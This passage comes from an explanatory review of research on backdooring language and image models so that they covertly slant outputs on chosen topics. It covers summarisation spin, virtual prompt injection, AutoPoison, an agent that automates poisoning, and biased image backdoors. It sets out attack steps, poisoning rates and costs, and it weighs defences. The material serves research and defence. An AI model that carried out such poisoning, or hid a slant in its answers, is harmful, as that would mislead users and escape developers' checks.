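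The best settings are hard to predict. With α fixed at 0.95, for example, the share of positive triggered summaries was 73.6% when c was 8 and 54.4% when c was 16. The researchers did not report how much results varied between repeated runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

### Padding and other loopholes

Training programs process summaries in batches and add padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. If a batch contains summaries of 20 and 60 tokens, the shorter one gets 40 padding tokens. The main loss excludes these positions. If the classifier's loss included them, the model could write a neutral summary and fill the padding with positive words without increasing the main loss.

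Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov closed this loophole with a mask that multiplies the pseudo-word by 0 wherever the human summary has padding and by 1 elsewhere. They also masked the special tokens that mark the start and end of a summary.

A similar loophole appeared when the researchers tried to spin BART before it had been trained to summarise. At that stage, training hides a small share of the tokens in a text, and the main loss depends only on how well the model fills them in. When the classifier scored every token, the model quickly degenerated, because it could change the other tokens without affecting the main loss. The researchers fixed this by having the classifier score only the hidden tokens, although this gave it less context for judging sentiment.

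### Matching the vocabularies

The summarisation model and the classifier also need to number their tokens the same way. A program makes a pseudo-word by multiplying the first probability by the first embedding, the second by the second, and so on. If token 500 is "lion" in one model and "tax" in the other, the classifier receives nonsense.

This was not a problem for BART, because the classifiers used the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens and numbers them. For other models, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov developed two solutions:

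- A large table links every token in one vocabulary to its equivalents in the other. If a token corresponds to two tokens in the classifier's vocabulary, each gets half of its probability. For two vocabularies of 50,000 tokens, the table takes up about 14 GB of memory.
- A simpler method uses only the first of the corresponding tokens, and marks a token as unknown if it has no match.

The simpler method worked well for GPT-2, which shares 49,407 of its 50,257 tokens with the sentiment classifier. The German-English translation model shares only 40% of its tokens with the classifier, and the Russian-English model 33%. The researchers wrote that the lost content affected both the translation and the slant.

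Tejaswi and colleagues used an even simpler method, replacing the embedding of every unmatched token with zeros. Steering still improved the chatbot's replies even when only about half of the tokens matched. An attacker can therefore use a classifier with a different vocabulary, but it is easier to choose one with the same vocabulary or train one from the same base model.

### Using a spun model to write training examples

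An attacker who has one spun model can use it to write slanted summaries for poisoning another model's training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov inserted the trigger into the 204,045 training articles and ran their spun model on them. They discarded every summary with a sentiment score below 0.5 or a ROUGE-1 score below 30, which left 79,960 examples. An attacker today can skip task stacking and have an ordinary language model write the examples. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* describes one such attack, virtual prompt injection, as poisoning the data that teaches a model to follow instructions.

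## How well did spinning work in the original experiments?

In the main experiment by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, the share of positive summaries rose from 41% to 65% when the trigger was present, leaving about a third negative. On other tasks, the results ranged from near-complete success to almost no effect.

These results come from small models from 2021. The main summarisation model, BART-base, has one-fiftieth as many parameters as the models Liu and colleagues attacked with emotional triggers. The researchers trained it in batches of four examples, whereas developers of such models often used batches of thousands. They also tried to keep each run under 24 hours.

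### How the researchers measured success

They used three standard scores to check that the models could still do their main tasks:

- ROUGE measures how much a summary overlaps with a human one. Besides ROUGE-1, there are versions that count pairs of words (ROUGE-2) or use the longest matching sequence (ROUGE-L).
- BLEU does something similar for translations, averaging the matches for sequences of one to four words.
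- Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next token in real text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 26 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 26 equally likely tokens.

To measure the slant, they ran a classifier on the outputs and counted how many received the label the attacker wanted.

Each test compared three summaries of the same article: the spun model's summary without the trigger, the spun model's summary with the trigger inserted, and the original model's summary with the trigger inserted. The third shows whether the trigger word alone changes the summary. In the first version of the work, inserting the trigger slightly reduced the quality of the original model's summaries, lowering their ROUGE-1 score from 41.63 to 41.01, and left the share of positive summaries at 41%.

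The trigger in most of the later tests was "Bolshevik", which replaced a name in each article, so the test articles were artificial in the same way as the training articles. An attacker would care about real articles that mention a real politician or company, but the researchers did not report separate results for articles that already contained the trigger.

### Summaries of BBC articles

The main experiments used XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, of which 11,332 were for testing. The table shows how many summaries passed each of the attacker's tests. The last column is the rise in the pass rate divided by the share of summaries that originally failed. For positive sentiment, this is 24.1 / 58.8, or 41%.

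| Attacker's test | Original model | Spun model with trigger | Rise | Rise as a share of original failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 41.2% | 65.3% | 24.1 points | 41% |
| Negative sentiment | 58.8% | 73.6% | 14.8 points | 36% |
| Toxic language | 31.3% | 48.9% | 17.6 points | 26% |
| Insult | 8.0% | 21.4% | 13.4 points | 15% |
| Supports "success" | 14.6% | 43.4% | 28.8 points | 34% |
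| Supports "disaster" | 9.3% | 47.6% | 38.3 points | 42% |

Each spin changed fewer than half of the summaries that would otherwise have lacked the intended spin. Spinning was therefore much less reliable than backdoors in classifiers, which often succeed more than 90% of the time. But someone spreading propaganda doesn't need every summary to be slanted, and a model that praised a company every time might look suspicious.

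Spinning lowered ROUGE scores slightly. On triggered articles, ROUGE-1 fell from 41.7 to 40.2 with positive spin, 40.3 with toxic spin, and 38.8 with "success" spin. As the lion summaries showed, a summary can have a good ROUGE score and still be inaccurate.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote that the spin sometimes failed because an article was too negative to summarise positively, or because of where the trigger appeared in the article, which the attacker cannot control.

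The researchers expected newer and larger models to give even better results, but their evidence is mixed. BART-large, with 406 million parameters, wrote better triggered summaries than BART-base, scoring 42.9 on ROUGE-1, but only 61.0% were positive. Longer training also weakened the spin. After 300,000 training steps instead of the usual 200,000, triggered summaries matched the human-written ones almost as closely as ordinary summaries did, but only 49% were positive.

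### Other datasets and tasks

The researchers also tried spinning on four more summarisation datasets, on text generation with GPT-2 and on translation. The table's accuracy column compares the original model with the spun model on triggered inputs, and the last three columns show the share of outputs with the chosen sentiment.

| Task | Accuracy | Original model | Spun, no trigger | Spun, with trigger |
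|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | ROUGE-1: 42.2 to 40.8 | 42.7% | 40.2% | 54.3% |
| SAMSum (dialogues) | ROUGE-1: 48.0 to 46.5 | 52.3% | 50.7% | 75.8% |
| BIGPATENT (patents) | ROUGE-1: 40.1 to 39.9 | 83.6% | 44.3% | 91.7% |
| Newsroom (news) | ROUGE-1: 38.6 to 35.0 | 48.9% | 48.4% | 51.3% |
| GPT-2 text generation | Perplexity: 26.3 to 29.4 | 48.3% | 34.8% | 94.4% |
| German to English | BLEU: 39.4 to 32.1 | 31.2% | 31.5% | 53.6% |
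| Russian to English | BLEU: 29.7 to 25.2 | 34.5% | 34.5% | 48.1% |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described the results on the other summarisation datasets as similar to those on XSum. That description fits SAMSum but not Newsroom, where the share of positive summaries rose by only 2.5 points and ROUGE-1 fell by 3.7, more than on any other summarisation dataset.

The paper does not explain the Newsroom result. The training may have been too short. Newsroom has 995,041 training articles, and 100,000 steps with four articles each would cover less than half of them, while the XSum model went through its data about four times. But longer training weakened the XSum spin, so this may not be the reason.

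GPT-2 had the strongest spin, probably because it had no article to summarise and could continue a text in almost any direction. Its perplexity rose from 26.3 to 29.4, a seemingly modest increase, but perplexity measures how well the model predicts existing news articles, so it would not show that the model's own writing kept repeating the word "fantastic".

Translation lost the most accuracy. The German-English model lost 7.3 BLEU points, almost a fifth of its score. In one example, it mistranslated a sentence about rangers looking for an escaped lion as one about "a disgraced lion". The researchers attributed the loss partly to the short texts. Replacing a random word with the trigger probably also lowered the score a little.

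### Changes when the trigger is absent

The XSum model with positive spin behaved almost normally on ordinary articles, but the patent model did not. Spinning cut the share of its ordinary summaries that were positive from 83.6% to 44.3%. GPT-2's ordinary text also became less positive, by 13.5 points.

The likely cause is the part of the loss that pushes ordinary outputs away from the slant. It can do more damage when most ordinary outputs already have the sentiment the attacker wants, as with the patents. The change makes the attack less stealthy, but someone who checked only ROUGE would probably miss it, because the patent model's ROUGE-1 score on ordinary patents fell only from 40.1 to 39.4. A victim would also need a clean model for comparison, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have.

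The patent result also raises doubts about the classifier, which learned sentiment from Yelp reviews of businesses. It is unclear what its "positive" label means for a dry description of an invention.

### Which triggers worked best?

In the first version of their work, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained models with positive spin for 15 triggers, including common words, rare words, pairs of words and joke names such as "Marsha Mellow". The share of positive summaries ranged from 49.6% for "David Attenborough" to 70.7% for "Mozilla", compared with 41.2% for the original model. The later version repeats these results.

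The results fall into two groups. Eight triggers reached between 62.8% and 70.7%, and the other seven between 49.6% and 52.5%. How common the trigger was doesn't explain the difference. "Mozilla" and "Studebaker" are both rare in the dataset, but "Mozilla" was in the stronger group and "Studebaker" reached only 50.2%. All three joke names were in the stronger group, which supports the claim that an attacker can spin a name nobody has written about before.

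The models with more slant also had lower ROUGE-1 scores on triggered articles, 39.3 to 40.2 against 40.8 to 41.0 for the other group. Training may have settled, partly by chance, on one of two compromises between summarising and slanting. Repeating the training several times for each trigger would test this, but the researchers gave only one result per trigger, so it is hard to know whether "David Attenborough" is a bad trigger or the attack just went badly that time.

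### Does the spin transfer to other models?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured how much of the slant reached the victim's summarisation model in each of the three supply-chain attacks. The first row of the table shows the original model for comparison.

| What the attacker tampered with | ROUGE-1 with trigger | Positive, no trigger | Positive, with trigger | Rise from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
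| Nothing (original model) | – | 41.2% | – | – |
| Training data | 40.6 | 43.3% | 53.7% | 12.5 points |
| Pretrained language model | 38.1 | 40.8% | 47.6% | 6.4 points |
| Finished summarisation model | 41.4 | 41.0% | 44.8% | 3.6 points |

Poisoning the training data worked best, preserving about half of the 24.1-point rise seen in the model that wrote the poisoned summaries. But it took 79,960 slanted summaries added to 204,045 clean ones, a poisoning rate of about 28%. By contrast, the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 was very effective at a rate of 0.15%.

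Such a dataset would be easy to spot. Every poisoned article contains the trigger, so a developer who counted words would find the same name in more than a quarter of the articles. Each poisoned article is also nearly identical to a clean one in the same dataset, and a search for near-duplicates would find the pairs. The researchers did not report results with fewer poisoned examples, so the experiment doesn't establish how many an attacker would need.

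For the second attack, the researchers spun BART before anyone had trained it to summarise, using a different collection of news articles from the victim's. After the victim trained the model on XSum, about a quarter as much slant remained as in the first attack. ROUGE-1 on triggered articles fell by 3.6 points, more than twice the drop in the first attack.

In the third attack, the victim trained a spun summarisation model for another 50,000 steps on clean articles, about one pass through XSum. This removed most of the slant. The remaining 3.6 points are probably not due to the choice of test articles, since the standard error with 11,332 articles is only about half a point, but they could be partly due to differences between training runs. The victim also used the same dataset as the attacker, and training on other articles might remove more or less of the slant.

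### The classifier judged its own work

The experiments used the same classifier to push the model towards positive summaries during training and to measure how positive its summaries were. This is a serious weakness, because the model might have learned to use words that this classifier scores highly, whether or not a person would find the text positive. For example, the classifier gave near-perfect scores to meaningless text from models trained without the compensatory losses.

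For GPT-2, the researchers also tried a second classifier, built from GPT-2 itself, and the share of positive text rose from 39.6% to 97.1%. This was a separate attack in which the second classifier replaced the first, and both were trained on the same Yelp reviews. It shows that the method works with more than one classifier, but it isn't an independent check of the results.

A better test would have used a classifier that played no part in training, or asked people to rate the summaries. Zhang and colleagues had used human raters in 2020 to test their attack that made GPT-2 insult its readers. The published examples of spun summaries suggest the slant is often real, since most people would call "badass" a compliment and "lazy" an insult. But we can't tell from a few examples how many of the 65.3% a person would call positive.

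Later researchers have used general-purpose language models as judges. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o mini rates how favourable, persuasive and specific a reply about Joe Biden is. These ratings produce a score from −1, for the most effective support, to 1, for the most effective criticism. Unlike a sentiment classifier, this score takes into account the reply's attitude towards the attacker's target. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* uses a simpler negativity scale from 0 to 10.

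Nobody seems to have independently repeated the 2021 experiments. *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (2024) also covers BART and similar summarisation models but uses different attacks, so it does not confirm the figures for spinning.

### Do slanted summaries change readers' opinions?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test their summaries on readers and left this for future work. Other researchers have since studied how people respond to slanted AI text, but not text from spun models.

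In the closest test, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (*First Impressions*, 2026) reversed the sentiment of Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews for four products. For example, a camera's autofocus was fast in one version and slow in the other. The 278 participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading the AI summary, and again after reading some customer reviews. About half saw the summary before the reviews, and the others saw the reviews first.

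On average, the AI summary moved people's opinion of the product by 0.64 points on a five-point scale, in the direction of the slant. The effect depended heavily on the kind of slant and the order. The fitted model implies these average shifts:

| | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |
| After the reviews | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |

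Negative summaries may have had more effect because the seller's description had already made people favourable to the product, leaving less room to improve their opinion. If the same pattern holds for news, an attacker would do better to damage a rival than to promote a client. Readers who rely on a summary instead of the article would also be more exposed, since in this experiment the summary had less influence on people who had already read the reviews. The two versions of each summary made opposite factual claims, so the experiment provides weaker evidence about subtle spin, such as a summary that mentions an earlier lion attack.

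A larger experiment found smaller effects. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary emphasising benefits, some had one emphasising harms, and some had none. Both kinds of summary moved people's attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The summaries emphasising harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. The summaries emphasising benefits had no clear effect on either.

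The most dramatic figures come from *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025). According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, participants said they would buy a product in 84% of cases after reading an AI summary of a review, compared with 52% after reading the review itself. The study had only 70 participants, and the researchers deliberately chose summaries that greatly changed the review's tone, so the typical effect is probably much smaller.

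Alessa and colleagues found that ordinary language models, with no planted backdoor, changed the sentiment of the original text in 26.42% of cases. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) tested 27 summarisation models on XSum and found that AI summaries often framed the news more than the human summaries did, through selective emphasis and omission. A spun model would therefore add its slant to one that may already be there, which could make the attack harder to notice.

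These studies make it plausible that a spun summary could influence its readers. But they tested products and health topics, and people may hold firmer views about a well-known politician than about a dog leash. A spun model would also have a smaller average effect than a summary chosen for its slant, because the trigger raised the share of positive summaries by only 24 percentage points in the main XSum experiment.

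## How are large language models made to slant their answers on a chosen topic?

In 2021, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov lacked slanted training examples, so they trained their model against a classifier, a method called task stacking. By 2023, commercial chatbots could answer a question properly while favouring one side when asked to, so an attacker only had to save their answers as training examples and no longer needed task stacking.

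Task stacking is still useful. In *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to work out which stored weights to alter in a running model so that it favours one brand over a rival.

### Virtual prompt injection

In virtual prompt injection, a model answers questions on a chosen topic as if each one ended with an instruction that the user never typed. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, introduced the attack. Let p be the hidden instruction, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively", and let x ⊕ p be the user's question x with that instruction added. The backdoored model M should behave as follows:

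- if x is about the chosen topic, M(x) is an answer to x ⊕ p;
- otherwise, M(x) is an answer to x.

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker gets a chatbot to write several hundred varied questions on the topic, such as a request to analyse Biden's health care plan.
2. The attacker adds the hidden instruction to each question and sends it to a capable model, called the teacher, which writes a slanted answer.
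3. The attacker deletes the instruction and pairs each plain question with its slanted answer.
4. The attacker gets these pairs into a dataset for instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a pretrained model to respond to requests. For example, they could publish the dataset or work for a company that supplies training data.

The finished dataset doesn't contain the instruction, so a search for it would find nothing. The slanted answers have little in common except their topic, so training can lower the loss most easily by linking the slant to the topic.

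The attacker could also be the company that runs the chatbot. It could get similar answers by secretly adding an instruction to every conversation, but users sometimes trick chatbots into revealing such instructions, and anyone who reviewed the logs could see them. Training the slant into the model's weights avoids both problems because there is no instruction to reveal or log.

### How far did the answers shift?

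Yan, Yadav and colleagues tested the attack on Alpaca, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 52,000 instruction examples. They replaced 520 of the examples (1%) with poisoned ones. The hidden instruction was to use a subtly more negative or more positive tone where appropriate. ChatGPT then classified the model's answers to 200 new questions on each topic as positive, neutral or negative.

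| Topic and slant | Clean model | Backdoored model | Rise | Rise as a share of the answers that could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0.0% | 44.5% | 44.5 points | 45% |
| OpenAI, negative | 6.0% | 72.0% | 66.0 points | 70% |
| Abortion, negative | 10.0% | 32.0% | 22.0 points | 24% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 93.0% | 10.5 points | 60% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82.0% | 97.0% | 15.0 points | 83% |
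| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 73.0% | 37.5 points | 58% |

Attacks meant to make the model negative about Biden and OpenAI shifted its answers by many more percentage points than attacks meant to make it positive. But the clean model was already positive about both in more than four-fifths of its answers, so fewer than a fifth could still become positive. On all three topics, the positive attack changed a larger share of the answers it could change than the negative attack did.

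Abortion was the hardest topic to slant negatively. The researchers suggest that the model's pretraining data included a long public debate about abortion but much less text about OpenAI, so the tone of its answers about OpenAI was easier to change.

Far fewer examples also had an effect. With 52 poisoned examples, 40% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 26 examples, 26% were. Raising the poisoning rate above 1% made little difference, partly because some questions, such as which president Biden served under, have one correct answer and leave no room for slant.

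The slant was mostly limited to the chosen topic. In the model made to be negative about Biden, the share of negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from zero to 1.5%, and the tone of answers about Donald Trump barely changed. The largest spillover was in the model slanted against OpenAI, where the share of negative answers about DeepMind, another AI company, rose from 6.2% to 11.5%.

Poisoning also worked better than asking the small model directly. When the researchers openly told the clean Alpaca to be more negative about Biden, only 11% of its answers were negative. The teacher, a more capable OpenAI model, reached 44% with the same instruction, almost the same rate as the poisoned Alpaca. The small model followed the instruction poorly, but it could learn to imitate the answers of a model that followed it better.

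The slanted answers were lower in quality. GPT-4 rated Alpaca's answers about Biden 7.3 out of 10 before the attack and 5.3 after it. The teacher model's rating fell by about the same amount, from 7.8 to 5.7, when the model was instructed to slant its answers, so the slant itself seems to cause the drop. Yan, Yadav and colleagues read some of the answers and thought people would find the bias hard to spot without checking other sources, but they did not test this on readers.

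This drop in quality makes filtering a possible defence. The researchers had ChatGPT rate every training example and kept only those it rated highly, about 9,200 in each experiment. For negative slant on Biden, the share of poisoned examples fell from 1% to 0.15%. For positive slant, it rose slightly, to 1.14%, so the filter was no better at removing praise than ordinary examples. The number of poisoned examples still fell from 520 to about 106, but only because the filter discarded more than 80% of the dataset.

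Adding ordinary examples on the same topic also weakened the attack. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the share of negative answers about Biden fell from 44.5% to 13% when the researchers added twice as many ordinary examples about him. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's topic would have to add such examples for every politician and company. Asking the finished model to avoid bias had almost no effect.

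The hidden instruction can also be about something other than opinions. In another experiment, the instruction was to insert a particular harmless line into any Python code the model wrote, and the line appeared in 39.6% of the poisoned model's answers to programming problems.

### Brand names and automated attacks

Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, used a similar method, AutoPoison, without limiting it to a topic. They asked GPT-3.5 to answer ordinary questions and mention McDonald's in each answer, then removed that request from the training data. Models trained on this data brought up McDonald's in unrelated conversations. One answer suggested a McDonald's-themed dinner party, and another wrongly listed McDonald's among Sweden's most famous companies.

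The researchers poisoned 1% to 10% of the training data. Among three sizes of OPT, a family of models from Meta, the larger ones mentioned the brand more often. Llama 2 resisted the attack better than two older models of similar size when 5% or less of the data was poisoned.

Their measure counts any mention of the brand as a success, whether or not it helps the brand. That would include a published answer that gives "McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain" as an example of an unpopular opinion.

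AutoPoison is also a poor way to slant a model's answers on one topic. Yan, Yadav and colleagues tested it by attaching their instruction about Biden to 520 random questions. Only 10.5% of the resulting model's answers about Biden were negative, compared with 44.5% for a model trained on poisoned questions about him.

*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) automated nearly the whole attack. An AI agent chooses a natural-sounding trigger, writes poisoned examples and checks whether each one reads naturally. It rewrites weak examples up to three times, discards those that still fail, and starts the fine-tuning. An attack with 100 examples took about 21 minutes and cost around $0.02 for the agent's model, plus about $0.30 to rent a processor.

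In the main test, the trigger was "fast food" and the payload was a recommendation of McDonald's. The researchers mixed the poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the attack success rate was 61% with ten poisoned examples, 89% with 100 and 96% with 200. They also uploaded 200 examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the resulting version of GPT-4o had an attack success rate of 99.85%.

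These figures may overstate the effect of the backdoor, because the main results don't include an unpoisoned model for comparison and an ordinary chatbot would probably name McDonald's in many answers about fast food. The attack was also much weaker on a harder task, in which the model was trained to recommend accepting any scientific paper that contained the trigger. The attack success rate reached only 56%, even with half of the training data poisoned.

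### When the model's builder is the attacker

All of these attacks can work with a small amount of poisoned data, which helps an attacker who has to hide it from the model's developer. A developer who wants to spread propaganda can use as much of it as they like. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* examines this case in more than 1,000 evaluations. The attacker fine-tunes a chat model, uploads it to a public site, and hopes that people will adopt it.

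The researchers used the same topics as Yan, Yadav and colleagues: abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. Their main model was the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They made between 5% and 100% of the fine-tuning data slanted, and compared five attacks:

- Virtual prompt injection, with GPT-4 as the teacher.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is ordinary training on slanted answers, here written by Llama 2 itself.
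- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a slanted answer to an ordinary one.
- The Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA), which activates only when several chosen words appear in different parts of the prompt.
- EmbedX, which alters the embeddings of ordinary words so that they act as triggers.

In some runs, each training answer was an ordinary answer followed by a slanted one. The researchers called this concatenation and hoped it would make the slant harder to remove without damaging the model.

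A different model, GPT-5-nano, rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the ratings by 10. The original Llama 2 scored 0.13. The table shows averages across the three topics and all poisoning rates.

| Attack | What activates it | Negative slant | Negative slant with concatenation | Positive slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt injection | The topic | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
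| DPO | The topic | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| SFT | The topic | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| EmbedX | Chosen words | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| CBA | Chosen words | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Virtual prompt injection was clearly the most effective attack at making the model's answers negative. A score of 0.48 means an average rating of 4.8 out of 10, not that 48% of the answers were negative. Positive slant hardly changed the score. The lowest result across all combinations of attack, topic and poisoning rate was 0.10, only 0.03 below the original model's score.

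The researchers conclude that attacks triggered by a topic are generally better at producing negative slant than attacks triggered by particular words. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because only virtual prompt injection used training answers written by GPT-4. SFT is also triggered by a topic, but it used Llama 2's own answers and did no better than EmbedX or CBA. The quality of the model that writes the answers may therefore matter more than the kind of trigger.

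SFT's average also doesn't show how abruptly its scores changed. They stayed close to the original model's until all of the training data was slanted, then jumped to 0.44 for Biden and 0.58 for OpenAI. A model trained only on hostile answers might become hostile about everything, but the study measured negativity only on the target topics, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

The effect of concatenation on virtual prompt injection depended on the topic. It raised the average score for abortion from about 0.23 to 0.49 but made little difference for OpenAI. A higher poisoning rate did not help. With concatenation, the score for Biden was 0.53 when 5% of the data was slanted and 0.45 when all of it was.

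To check whether the models were still useful, the researchers tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Llama 2 scored 0.46 both before the attacks and after virtual prompt injection. Most of the other attacks lowered the score only slightly, but DPO sometimes lowered it severely. DPO produced the highest negativity score in the main experiments, 0.61 for Biden, but that model's MMLU score fell to 0.21, below the 0.25 or so expected from random guessing among four options.

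The formula for DPO suggests a possible reason. Its loss for each pair of answers is

−log σ(β·g)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and g is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the slanted answer relative to the ordinary one. The loss depends only on this gap, so training can also lower it by making the ordinary answer extremely unlikely, even if that damages the model's other abilities. The researchers set β to 0.01. At that value, a gap of 100 reduces the loss only from 0.69 to 0.31, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart.

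### Why was positive slant so hard to produce?

Positive spin had seemed fairly easy in 2021, when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov raised the share of positive news summaries from 41% to 65%, a larger rise than they achieved with negative spin.

One difference is how positive the outputs were before the attack. Most summaries of BBC news were negative, so there was plenty of room to make them more positive. Chat models are usually polite and complimentary, and the researchers who attacked Llama 2 think this left them little to add. Similarly, 83.6% of the patent summaries from 2021 were positive before the attack, and the share rose by only 8.1 points.

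The scoring scale probably matters more. The instructions to GPT-5-nano define 0 as "no negativity" and use it for positive and supportive answers, so a neutral answer and a glowing one can both score close to 0. Since Llama 2 started at 0.13, even a perfect attack could lower its score by only 0.13, and an attack that turned balanced answers into advertisements might barely change the score.

The Alpaca experiments support this explanation. They used a separate label for positive answers, and the share of positive answers about abortion rose from 35.5% to 73%. This shows that a model can learn a strong positive slant from poisoned data, but Alpaca is a different model, so it doesn't prove that the attacks on Llama 2 produced hidden praise.

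The judge, GPT-5-nano, was not used in training, unlike the sentiment classifier from 2021. This makes it a fairer judge, but the researchers did not check its ratings against human ratings.

The researchers who attacked Llama 2 offer a further explanation, that positive answers are harder to learn. They measured the original model's perplexity on the slanted training answers. For Biden, it was 7.24 on the positive answers and 5.39 on the negative ones, so the model found the positive answers less predictable. They also compared the probabilities of the two complete answers, using the margin

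log P(negative answer) − log P(positive answer)

For Biden, the average margin was 18.89, which makes a typical negative answer about 160 million times as likely as its positive counterpart. The ratio is this large because small differences in the probability of each token multiply over a whole answer. At the perplexities above, a gap of this size would build up in about 64 tokens.

This result fits poorly with the idea that Llama 2 was already very positive, because if it normally wrote glowing answers, glowing training examples should have been easy for it to predict. More likely, its usual answers were mild and balanced, and the negativity scale cannot distinguish such answers from praise.

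### What did the defences achieve?

The same study tested two defences, CROW and CleanGen. CROW retrains the suspect model to make its internal activity more consistent. CleanGen uses a second model to replace suspicious words as the suspect model generates text.

The CROW defence removed little of the slant caused by virtual prompt injection. The average negativity score was still 0.39 without concatenation and 0.44 with it. On some topics, CROW increased the slant. When all of the training data was slanted and concatenated, the negativity score for Biden rose from 0.45 to 0.67. CROW also lowered the models' average MMLU scores from 0.46 to between 0.29 and 0.40 in the negative experiments, depending on the attack.

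CleanGen brought the average scores back to 0.13 or 0.14 and left MMLU scores almost unchanged. Its main drawback is that the user has to keep two models in memory. The test was unusually favourable, because the second model was the original Llama 2 from which the researchers had made the backdoored ones. A victim with a trusted copy of the original could use that instead, unless the attacker's version had some other advantage.

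CleanGen did much worse in the *AutoBackdoor* experiments. The ASR for recommending McDonald's was still 75.5% with CleanGen and 89.8% with CROW. Li and colleagues suggest that natural triggers and answers don't cause the abrupt changes that these defences are designed to detect. A simpler explanation for CleanGen's result may be that the second model also tends to recommend McDonald's. CleanGen would then keep the word, and the test would count the answer as a successful attack.

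### Slanted pictures

A request for a picture leaves even more unspecified than a request for a summary. Someone who asks for a picture of a president writing a letter hasn't said what the president looks like or is wearing. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024) used this gap to add details the user never requested.

The triggers were pairs of ordinary words. When a prompt contained both "president" and "writing", the model tended to draw a bald president in a red tie. The attack could also be used for advertising, for example by putting a Nike T-shirt on any boy who is eating.

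The method closely resembles virtual prompt injection. GPT-4 writes prompts that include the unwanted detail, and Midjourney, a commercial image generator, turns them into pictures. The attacker then removes the detail from each caption but leaves it in the picture. A program discards pictures that don't match their captions well enough. The researchers also added clean pictures for prompts with only one of the two trigger words, so that the model would learn to add the detail only when a prompt contains both. A set of 400 poisoned pictures cost about $13 to $18.

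The researchers tested different versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, on 300 varied prompts for each attack:

| Trigger words | Added detail | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "president", "writing" | Bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% |
| "professor", "cinematic" | A woman | 8.6% | 68.5% |
| "doctor", "reading" | Dark skin | 18.2% | 80.8% |
| "Einstein", "writing" | A top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% |

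The pictures matched their prompts about as well as the clean model's did. A second AI model labelled each picture as containing the detail or not, and its labels matched people's on 90% to 98% of the pictures in two checks. This is better evidence than the original spinning experiments had, although a top hat is easier to recognise than a favourable tone.

The triggers were less precise than the researchers intended. When a prompt contained only one of the words "professor" and "cinematic", the detail appeared in 49% of pictures on average, compared with 15% for the clean model. Further training on clean pictures weakened the slant but did not remove it.

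### Which of these attacks are spinning?

A spun model does what the user asked, responds to a trigger that occurs naturally, and can produce any output that passes the attacker's test. Several of these attacks meet only some of those conditions.

| Attack | Is it spinning? |
|---|---|
| Virtual prompt injection, opinions | Yes, since the model slants varied answers on one topic |
| Virtual prompt injection, Python code | No, because the attacker chose the exact line |
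| AutoPoison | No, because it has no trigger and inserts a fixed name |
| *AutoBackdoor*, recommendations | It resembles spinning, but the brand is fixed |
| *AutoBackdoor*, paper reviews | No, because the verdict is fixed whatever the paper's quality |
| SFT and DPO on Llama 2 | Probably, if the slant stays on the chosen topic |
| CBA and EmbedX on Llama 2 | Only in part, because the topic alone does not activate them |
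| Slanted pictures | Nearly, since the added detail is fixed but the rest of the picture can vary |

Virtual prompt injection counts as spinning because of how the finished model behaves, even though the training uses no classifier. The attacker tests whether an answer is negative about Biden, and countless answers can pass. Unlike the sentiment test from 2021, this test also depends on whom the answer is about.

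Recommendations are harder to classify because the same answer can satisfy both the user and the attacker. McDonald's, for example, is an acceptable answer to someone who wants fast food. But a defender can count how often the name appears, which is much easier than measuring a change in tone.

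## How much poisoned data does a large language model need, and does the backdoor survive later training?

The attacks on Alpaca and Llama 2 poisoned fine-tuning data, where a few hundred examples can make up 1% of the total. An attacker who can only publish text on the web has to poison pretraining data instead, and 0.1% of the data for a 13-billion-parameter model could be 260 million tokens. After pretraining, the developer trains the model further on data the attacker doesn't control, which might remove the backdoor before anyone uses the model.

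### Does the number or the percentage matter?

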